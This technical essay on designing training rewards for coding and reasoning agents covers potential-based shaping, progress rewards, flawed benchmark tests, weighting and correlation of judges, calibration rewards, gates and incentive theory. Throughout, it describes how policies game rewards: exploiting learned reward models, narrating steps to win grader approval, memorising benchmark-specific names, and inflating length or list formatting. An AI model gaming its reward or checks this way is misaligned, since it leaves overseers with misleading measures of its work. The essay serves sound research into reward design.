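With a test reward of 1 or 0 added, a passing patch earns 0.6 and a failing one −0.4, regardless of how the agent worked. The potentials along the way cancel, leaving only the starting potential, which is subtracted from the test reward. This starting potential is the same for every attempt at a task, so the best policy would stay the same even if the estimates were badly wrong. The agent also gains nothing by repeating a step. If it reproduces the bug, discards the work and reproduces the bug again, it earns +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which adds up to the same +0.1 it would earn by reproducing the bug once.

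A flat bonus for every step the grader approves changes the goal. Training can then favour a method that passes the tests less often, as with the agent that narrated every step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any bonus scheme without the potential-based form will change the best policy in at least one task.

Another mistake is to reward each step by the chance of success instead of the change in that chance. An agent that had found the cause could then rerun the same command indefinitely and collect 0.8 each time. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that even in tasks of fixed length, such rewards can produce a policy that falls short of the best one by a third of the maximum reward. Several automated methods for training step reward models use the estimated chance of success as the score.

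Judging from the formulas, whether potential-based bonuses help depends on how the optimiser assigns credit. In its usual form, GRPO gives each attempt a single total and subtracts the group's average. The bonuses add the same −0.4 to every total, so the subtraction removes them and the update is the same as with the tests alone. The bonuses can make a difference only if the trainer credits steps separately. Reproducing the bug could then earn +0.1 even in an attempt that later fails. If the potentials are the policy's true chances of success, this credit is right on average and less noisy than the final test result.

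### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method for mathematical reasoning. Earlier step reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. Setlur and colleagues argue that these models should instead reward each step for progress, which they define as the change in the probability of reaching the right answer.

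In one example, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, while a step from a weaker position raises it by 20. A search that ranks steps by the resulting chance of success keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. Ranking by progress, meaning the change in that chance, would reverse the choice.

The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the trained policy finishes it, progress adds nothing to the average update, because the outcome reward already gives each step that credit in expectation. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second model, called the prover. A very strong prover is a poor choice because it can recover from almost any step, so all steps score near zero, and a very weak one is no better because it fails whatever step it starts from. The best provers distinguish between the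 steps that the policy produces, and some of them are weaker than the policy.

In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as learning from outcomes alone, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. Searching with the progress model was more than 8% more accurate than reranking finished solutions with an outcome model, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. These gains are compatible with the prediction that step scores mainly affect speed, because real runs stop long before the policy has explored every approach. The trained models also solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve even with a very large number of attempts.

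The method doesn't fully keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping. With a step weight of α, a step's credit is the policy's chance of success after it plus α times the prover's progress. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, but the prover succeeds 30% of the time after A and 70% after B. Training favours B once α is above 0.25, although the policy does better with A. This example is an inference from the method's formula. The prover's progress would cancel as before if it were summed over a whole attempt, but here each step is credited only with its own progress.

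Progress rewards also suit some goals better than others. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and their reward can encourage such steps. This is acceptable if only the answer matters, but a reward for training a tutor needs to score whether its explanations are correct.

### How much outcomes can teach

Jia and colleagues asked whether a learner that sees only outcomes is at a fundamental disadvantage. In their main setting, the learner has a fixed set of *n* recorded attempts, each with *H* steps. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only each attempt's total. It fits a step-reward function so that its sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards.

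The obvious danger is that errors cancel. A fitted function could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3 and still match every total. A new policy that takes the first step without the second would then look better than it is. The theorem limits this error for any new policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|*J*ᵣ(π) − *J*(π)| ≲ *H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|𝓡|/δ) / *n*)

*J*(π) is the policy's true average reward, and *J*ᵣ(π) is its average under the fitted step rewards. |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions, which must include the true one, and ≲ hides a constant factor. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded attempts did.

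Coverage of single steps is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole attempts. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, the recorded attempts chose both options equally often, and earlier choices do not affect the situation at later steps. A policy that always picks the first option takes each of its actions twice as often as they appear in the data, so *C* is 2. But it produces its full sequence of ten choices 1,024 times as often. Before this result, researchers usually assumed that learning from totals required coverage of whole attempts.

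The smaller kind is enough because different attempts pass through the same situations. If the errors before a situation varied a lot between attempts, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. A good fit therefore means that the errors are nearly constant on each side of any frequently visited situation. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms rather than from outcomes containing too little information.

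These conditions are hard for language models to meet. A model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so once two attempts differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then reduces to coverage of whole attempts, so the figure of 1,024 applies again. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, and its bound implies that the number of attempts needed may grow with the cube of *H*.

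The result also doesn't extend to every learner that gathers its own data, as learners do in reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when the task has a suitable structure. But they also construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on *d* unknown parameters. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to *d*², while one that sees only outcomes needs a number exponential in *d*. True step rewards can therefore be much more informative than outcomes, but a step grader only estimates them.

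### Long agent tasks

DeepSeek (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1 without learned step scores. For reasoning tasks, it used rules that check accuracy and format, which Wu classes as automated feedback. The company gave three reasons for dropping step rewards. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy can exploit a learned reward model, which then needs retraining and complicates the whole process. The company also avoided learned outcome models in these tasks for this third reason. It considered step models good at reranking finished answers, consistent with Lightman and colleagues' findings, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in training.

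Individual steps are harder to judge for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than in mathematics, so step reward models for agents have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Opening a particular file, for example, is neither right nor wrong in itself. Such a step score forecasts the result of the outcome check. Because it draws on many attempts, it can average out the check's random errors, but, like the grader that echoes the tests, it will reproduce any systematic ones.

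*VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying naively on learned step scores as the main reward, because policies can exploit flaws in the scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing these scores, where possible, with programmed checks on each step, such as whether an operation returned the expected type of data. These checks need no human labels, but they apply only to what a program can verify.

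Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a recent coding agent trained with a reward that has only two terms:

*R* = *S* − λ*C*

*S* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, *C* is its cost, and λ depends on how much effort the user wants the agent to spend. On the company's benchmark, the agent averages 53 to 98 steps per task, depending on the effort level. Training raised the score of the underlying model, Kimi K3, from 44.2% to 50.0%. An outcome check and a cost penalty are therefore enough to improve an already strong agent on long tasks, though step scores might have improved it further or faster.

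The cost term accumulates step by step and is meant to change the goal. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, an agent should spend another dollar only if doing so raised its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This is appropriate because users pay the cost, so it is part of the result's value.

Developers still take different approaches. Systems such as *SWE-TRACE* and *Orchard* use rubrics to grade how an agent works, and Cursor penalizes some kinds of tool calls. Cognition instead worked on the outcome check, using earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in the programs that decide whether an attempt succeeded.

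### Tests that misjudge patches

Software tests can pass incorrect code or fail correct code, and the best evidence on how often they do comes from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems based on issues in 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives the code and a description of the issue, then edits the code, and unit tests grade the result. Three software experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

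OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. The company chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution does not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.

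The audited problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. But the best models were solving 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model can fix the issue and still fail because it chose another name. Used as a training reward, this check would consistently reward guessing or remembering names, and the policy would learn to do so. If eight attempts all fix the issue but only one happens to use the expected name, GRPO's averaging step gives that attempt a weight of +7/8 and each of the others −1/8. OpenAI found signs of such memory in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model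 recalled a parameter in its reasoning that the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for, and guessed roughly which software version had introduced it.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers reported most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. An automated review put this figure at 4.1%, so even careful auditors may disagree about how often tests accept bad work.

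A stricter check is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write the grading criteria and spend more than 40 hours on each task. A patch must satisfy some criteria, called blockers, to score at all, while the others affect only the size of the score. The graders run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, and check that the patch stays within the scope of the task. A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's code so that good work isn't rejected over a function's name. Each maintainer also tested the grading by trying to write a bad patch that would pass and a good one that would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro.

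Some of the criteria concern qualities that no behavioural test could detect. In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but a later change to the function would have split the message, so the patch failed the maintainer's criteria.

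Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and 43% more blockers, many of them about thoroughness. For example, a prompt might describe a bug in one part of the code that also occurs in a sibling part, and a thorough agent should fix both places. Claude Opus 5.5, the top model at the benchmark's release, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The tasks changed along with the grading, so the stricter criteria may explain only part of these drops.

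When tests err, the best extra signal under the reward rule is the one most informative about the patch's value, which may not be a score on the steps. A step grader could record whether the agent searched for the sibling bug, but a better test can check directly whether the bug is gone. The case for step scores is stronger when the flaw is hard to see in the finished work, or when inspecting the result properly would take more work than reading the log.

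## Combining rater scores, rubrics and auxiliary metrics

A signal that improves the estimate of a patch's value can still make the reward worse if the trainer gives it the wrong weight or combines it badly with the other signals. Holmström's principal avoids both problems by setting a separate wage for every combination of signals. Most trainers add up scores instead, so they have to choose the weights and decide whether adding is the right operation.

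### Weights for precision and weights for value

The standard rule in economics comes from Banker and Datar (1989), in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*. When signals have independent, normally distributed errors, each one's weight should be proportional to its sensitivity times its precision. Sensitivity, *b*, is how much the signal's average rises with one more unit of effort, and precision is 1 divided by the variance σ² of its errors:

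*w*₁/*w*₂ = (*b*₁/σ₁²) / (*b*₂/σ₂²)

For such signals, Holmström's likelihood ratio *f*ₐ/*f* is a weighted sum with these weights, so the total contains all the signals' information about effort.

Suppose an extra hour of careful work raises a contractor's test score by 6 points and a reviewer's readability score by 3, both on a scale of 100. Luck accounts for a standard deviation of 10 points in the test score and 5 in the readability score. Dividing each gain by the score's variance gives weights in the ratio 6/100 to 3/25, or 1 to 2. Each readability point gets twice the weight of a test point because the readability score rises half as much with the extra work but has a quarter of the variance.

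By contrast, under Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's rule, a client who values a point on each score equally would give the scores equal weight, however noisy they are.

Weighting by value suits a training reward better. In Banker and Datar's model, the contractor only decides how hard to work, and effort raises both scores together, so the weights affect how accurately pay tracks effort but not the balance between tests and readability. A policy can raise one score by lowering the other. If readability counts double, a policy that loses 1.5 test points to gain 1 readability point earns 0.5 more reward, but the result is worth 0.5 less to a trainer who values the two equally.

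Precision still matters when several signals measure the same quality. Suppose the quality of patches has a standard deviation of 1, and two reviewers report it with independent errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for reviewer A and 2 for reviewer B. The best estimate of quality is 0.44*A* + 0.11*B*, which gives A four times the weight of B. This is Banker and Datar's ratio with quality in place of effort. A reasonable training procedure, inferred from the two theories, is to weight signals by precision when estimating each quality, then weight the estimates by how much the trainer values each quality.

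A result in Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, shows what a wrong weight costs. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best response to a reward *r* raises the average value *v* by

Cov(*v*, exp(*r*/β)/*Z*)

where *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β), and both *Z* and the covariance refer to the reference policy's outputs. When training changes the policy only slightly, this is close to Cov(*v*, *r*)/β, and the divergence from the reference is close to Var(*r*)/(2β²). For a given amount of drift, the gain is therefore proportional to the correlation between the reward and the value.

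If each reviewer always makes the same error on the same patch, reviewer A's score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Adding reviewer B's score at a quarter of A's weight raises the correlation to 0.75, but adding it at equal weight lowers the correlation to 0.67. Giving an informative signal too much weight can therefore make a reward worse, even when nobody manipulates the signal.

A trainer can check the weights before training by scoring a sample of patches from the reference policy and comparing the scores with a trusted assessment of the patches' value. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend this method for choosing between reward models. In their tests, the estimated gain usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt, although small penalties needed more. The estimate describes the best response to the reward, and the training algorithms they tested, including GRPO,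 fell well short of that response.

### Duplicates and shared errors

Adding an exact duplicate of a signal to a summed reward doubles that signal's weight without adding information. Suppose the reward is *T* + 0.6*J*. A passing patch that the reviewer rejects gets 1, and a failing patch that the reviewer approves gets 0.6. If the trainer adds a second reviewer with weight 0.6 who always agrees with the first, the failing patch gets 1.2, more than the passing patch, which still gets 1. The second reviewer doesn't change the estimated value of either patch, so the two reviewers should share the original weight of 0.6.

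Rubrics can contain duplicate criteria that are hard to notice because they are worded differently. If three of ten equally weighted criteria check whether the patch fixes the cause, that quality gets 30% of the weight.

Graders who agree often, but not always, are partial duplicates. Suppose *n* graders each report the true quality plus an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

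Var(mean error) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

More graders shrink the last term towards zero but leave ρσ² untouched. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.5.

| Graders | Variance of the average | Independent graders that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625σ² | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.53σ² | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.5σ² | 2 |

Measured correlations between language models' errors are not far below 0.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge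 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or with a standard statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many items. But the figure was almost the same on a comparison task from a reward-model benchmark, where nine judges provided two effective votes.

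Replacing one model with another from a different company helps less than it might seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model used as a judge tended to overrate less accurate models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

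Even judges of different types may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster judges called decision models. The two types made correlated errors, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading of the criteria, similar training and reluctance to award top grades, but the data could not distinguish between them.

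The formula for *n* graders also assumes that the errors stay the same during training, but an optimiser shifts the outputs towards those that the graders overrate. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether combining several reward models prevents this, using ensembles of five models from the T5 family. In some ensembles the models were pretrained separately, while in others they shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for the final stage.

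The ensembles chose better summaries than a single reward model did, as judged by a larger reward model. The larger model scored the best-of-several choice higher than the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a single model chose, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining, and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. The formula predicts this ordering, because separate pretraining makes the errors less correlated.

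Reinforcement learning still exploited errors shared by all the reward models in the ensemble. In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the reward models' training data, to outputs where all the models were wrong in the same direction.

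Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that the members' shared average reward would produce, including any shared bias. With β = 0.25, a shared error of 0.5 in a patch's favour multiplies its odds against an equally good patch by *e*², or about 7.4, and adding more graders with the same bias does not reduce that factor.

A trainer choosing another grader should therefore consider how its errors correlate with those of the graders already in use. Suppose the current grader's errors have a variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate grader whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's reduces the variance of the best weighted average to 0.9. Adding a grader with twice the error variance but independent errors reduces it to 0.67. As in the informativeness principle, what matters is how much a signal adds to the others, rather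 than how good it is alone. This is also a reason to combine different kinds of evidence, such as running the code as well as asking models to read it.

Another way to reduce errors is to remove information from a reward model. An ordinary reward model can use any feature that happens to accompany preferred answers in its training data. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compress each answer *X* into a code *S* and compute the score from the code alone. They train the model to maximise

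*I*(*S*; *Y*) − γ · *I*(*X*; *S* | *Y*)

Here *Y* is the human preference and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The objective rewards the model for keeping information that predicts the preference and penalises it, with weight γ, for keeping anything else about the answer. The ideal code would be a sufficient statistic for the preference and contain nothing else. In the paper's experiments, this filter made policies less likely to exploit the reward model. It can't remove a feature that raters favour for bad reasons, because that feature predicts their preferences.

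### Stated confidence

Weighted sums can't use every informative signal, so Holmström's warning about restricted contracts applies to them. Task difficulty was one example of a signal they can't use, and an agent's stated confidence in its answer is another.

Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability *q* that the answer is right. Let *C* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the trainer adds *q* to the reward with a positive weight, the model gets the most reward by always stating *q* = 1, and with a negative weight, by always stating *q* = 0. For the model to do best by reporting its true confidence, a higher *q* has to raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. A reward that adds separate terms for *C* and *q* cannot do this.

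Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for miscalibration from the usual reward for correctness:

*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

Because *C* is 0 or 1, this simplifies to 2*qC* − *q*². The product *qC* makes the effect of confidence depend on whether the answer is right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
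| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer is right with probability *p* and the model states probability *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

A logarithmic penalty also makes honest confidence optimal for any given answer, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If a model reports 50% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could instead give an answer that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence and receive 0. Deliberate error gives a higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

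Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that used the model's stated confidence as well as a correctness check. The 20,000 training questions required combining facts from several passages, some of which were removed so that the model often lacked the evidence to answer. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was 63.0% with correctness alone and 62.1% with the new reward. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 with the new reward.

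On mathematics problems, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did equally well, but that approach requires running two large models, and its confidence estimates were less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. In the coding example, the same formula could use the agent's stated probability that its patch removes the bug, if the trainer can reliably check whether it does.

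### Sums, gates and constraints

A trainer with two yes-or-no signals can set a separate reward for each of the four combinations. With 20 such signals there are more than a million combinations, so the trainer needs a formula instead.

A sum lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. A gate gives no credit for the other signals unless the patch passes the tests. With a constraint, training pushes the policy to pass as many tests as possible while keeping the average of another signal above some level.

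For the agent that could either investigate quietly or narrate its steps, narration cut the pass rate from 80% to 70% but raised the step grader's approval from 50% to 90%. Under the sum *T* + *wG*, narration therefore earns a higher expected reward once *w* exceeds 0.25. Under the gate *T* · (1 + *wG*), with the grader's verdict independent of the tests, the threshold rises to about 0.43. The gate offers more protection, but above that threshold the agent can still increase its reward by giving up some passes for approval.

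Suppose the trainer requires an approval rate of at least 60%. The best policy then narrates a quarter of the time and passes 77.5% of the tests. A common way to enforce such a constraint is to use the reward *T* + λ(*G* − 0.6), raising λ when approval is below 60% and lowering it when approval is above 60%. In this example λ settles around 0.25, where quiet investigation and narration earn the same reward. The constraint is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum whose weight is adjusted during training. Constraints suit a trainer who can say how much of a quality is enough but not how many test passes it is worth.

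When one reward is much easier to earn than another, a gate has become a popular remedy: the model receives the easy reward only after it has earned the difficult one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, and found that a model may concentrate on the easy reward even when the difficult one has a larger weight. Gating the easy reward worked better than increasing the difficult one's weight, and it also made the effects of changing the weights more predictable.

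The right form depends on how reliable the gating signal is. If the tests are exact and a failing patch has no value, a gate matches the estimated value. But if the tests sometimes reject good patches, a gate discards useful evidence. In the earlier example of tests and a reviewer, a failed patch had a 30% chance of being a genuine fix if the reviewer approved and 5% otherwise, but a gate would give zero in both cases. A strict gate also leaves the policy with nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails, whereas a sum would still give the more promising attempts a higher reward.

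### Putting rewards on a common scale

The optimiser can change the balance between signals after the trainer sets their weights. If the trainer adds two yes-or-no rewards before GRPO normalises the total, dividing by the standard deviation can remove the difference between earning one and earning both.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts at a task that offers two rewards of 1 each. If one attempt earns a total of 0 and the other 1, their normalised scores are −0.71 and +0.71. The scores are the same if one earns 0 and the other 2. GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately before adding them. The attempt that earns both rewards then scores +1.41, twice as much as one that earns a single reward. A final step rescales the scores across the batch to keep the size of the updates stable.

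GDPO changes how the optimiser uses the existing signals without adding new ones. In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning to call software tools, it scored higher than GRPO for both correct calls and correct format. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, correctness was similar but the model failed to learn the format. On AIME problems, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for a small DeepSeek model and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B, and kept more answers within the length limit.

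A drawback of separate normalisation is that it gives every reward the same spread within a group, regardless of how much the original differences mattered. Suppose half of a group's patches pass the tests, so that *T* has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01. In an ordinary sum, the reviewer's scores have almost no influence. After separate normalisation, they have as much influence as the tests, even if their small variations are noise. A trainer who uses the method should therefore choose new weights for the normalised scores rather than reuse weights chosen for the raw ones.

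### Rubrics as rewards

Trainers increasingly use rubrics to score tasks that have no test suite or answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had strong language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by reference answers. They compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge model checks each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. In the implicit version, the judge reads the rubric and gives the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10.

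The implicit version did better overall. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums give the trainer more control but "can be brittle". For example, if a rubric has one essential, two important and two optional criteria, an answer to a medical question that omits the essential advice to seek emergency care but meets the other criteria still scores 2.0 out of 3.0. A judge that gives one overall score can treat the omission as decisive, much as a gate would, but the trainer can't see exactly how the judge combined the criteria.

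They also measured what each addition to the judge's instructions contributed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge received along with the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
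| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer was enough to get most of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%, so much of the rubric's benefit probably comes from its information and not its format. But a rubric written without a reference answer helped as much. A model stronger than the judge wrote it, so it may have contained some of that model's knowledge. In a separate comparison, a single generic rubric did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

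These scores may overstate the improvement because GPT-4o mini was the judge both during training and in the main evaluations. Any errors it made in training could also have raised the final score. Multiple-choice science questions provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. On these, the best rubric method improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

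*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) brings subject-matter experts' feedback into rewards for agents. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is right.

The survey also reports that using exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better in training than using either alone. DeepSeek-R1's last stage of training similarly used rules for reasoning tasks and preference models for general requests. Dividing the tasks this way avoids having to decide how much weight to give correctness relative to a judge's score. A coding agent's trainer can't always avoid that decision, because a single patch has to both work and be readable.

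## Signals that lose information once they are rewarded

A trainer usually estimates what a signal implies from outputs of the reference policy, which has not yet been rewarded for that signal. The estimate is useful only if it stays accurate once training rewards the signal. Holmström's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the principal knows how likely every signal value is under every action, including dishonest ones, but a trainer does not know these probabilities.

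Rewarding test results in American schools can go wrong in two ways. When schools reward results in mathematics, teachers may neglect social skills, which are harder to measure. The mathematics score can still be accurate, but it is a poor guide to the whole education, which calls for a broader or weaker reward. Cheating also makes the signal itself less informative. Holmström recounts an investigation in Atlanta that found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers, so those scores no longer measured even mathematics.

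### Effort on the wrong task

Suppose a contractor can put effort *e*₁ into fixing a bug and *e*₂ into tidying code that the client doesn't care about. A reviewer's score, *x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂, rises equally with both, but only *e*₁ has value. Holmström, building on George Baker's 1992 work, uses this structure to illustrate a measure that is misaligned with the principal's goal. Assume each kind of effort costs the contractor half its square.

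If the client pays α per point, the contractor raises each kind of effort until one more unit costs α, so *e*₁ = *e*₂ = α. The surplus that the two parties share is

α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α²

At a rate of 1, the contractor does the right amount of fixing, but the wasted tidying uses up the entire surplus. The best rate is 1/2, which yields a surplus of 1/4. If the client could pay for *e*₁ alone, a rate of 1 would yield 1/2. The example involves no luck, so the weak incentive has nothing to do with risk.

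If the client also observes *y* = *e*₂, the amount of tidying, paying for *x* − *y* at a rate of 1 restores the full surplus of 1/2. The extra signal is valuable even though tidying is worthless, because the client can use it to subtract tidying's contribution from the score. Random errors in *y* would not reduce the surplus if they averaged zero and the contractor were indifferent to risk.

Suppose the costs are the same, the value is *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂, and the measure is *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂. The best pay rate achieves a fraction cos²θ of the best possible surplus, where θ is the angle between (*p*₁, *p*₂) and (*g*₁, *g*₂). In the tidying example, the angle is 45 degrees and the fraction is one half. A noisy measure that is well aligned with the value can therefore be more useful to a risk-neutral learner than a precise measure that is poorly aligned.

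The same numbers apply to training with a KL penalty. If a feature of the reference policy's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, shifting its average by *e* produces a KL divergence of *e*²/2. With two such independent features and a penalty of strength 1, the best reward based on *x* alone is *x*/2. This is also the estimated value, because each extra point of *x* in the reference outputs comes with half a point of *e*₁ on average. Training then raises both features by 1/2. One of those increases is useless, but the estimate is still right, so the signal has lost no information.

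Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why it can be best to offer no incentive for a task, even one that can be measured perfectly. Suppose a contractor will work eight hours for a flat wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between fixing bugs and keeping the code maintainable. Tests measure bug fixing perfectly, but nobody can measure maintainability. The value to the client is the hours spent on bugs multiplied by the hours spent on maintainability. Under a flat wage, the contractor is willing to spend four hours on each, as the client prefers, and the work is worth 16. With any bonus for passing tests, the contractor spends all eight hours on bugs, and the work is worth 0.

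This conclusion holds only if the two tasks compete for the contractor's time and the contractor would do some work without a bonus. If working on one task doesn't make the other harder, the perfectly measured task should get its full incentive. A coding agent can often make a patch both correct and readable, so these goals may compete less than the contractor's tasks do. They compete more when the agent has limited tokens, or when a quick workaround passes the tests as well as a careful repair.

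### Manipulation that varies from case to case

A rewarded signal loses information when some people manipulate it more than others. If everyone inflated it by the same amount, its user could subtract that amount and lose nothing. But a consumer can, for example, improve a credit score by spreading spending across several cards, without becoming less likely to default. A lender who sees a high score can't tell whether the borrower is reliable or has manipulated the score.

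Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how strongly a decision should depend on such a signal. In one of their applications, a search engine wants to rank websites by their true relevance η. Each site has its own ability to game the ranking, γ. If the search engine gives the observed signal *x* a weight of β, a site responds by raising it to

*x* = η + *m*βγ

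where *m* measures how easy the signal is to manipulate. The search engine estimates relevance as β*x* plus a constant. When *m*, the variance of η and the variance of γ are all 1, and relevance is unrelated to gaming ability, the average squared error of the best such estimate is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

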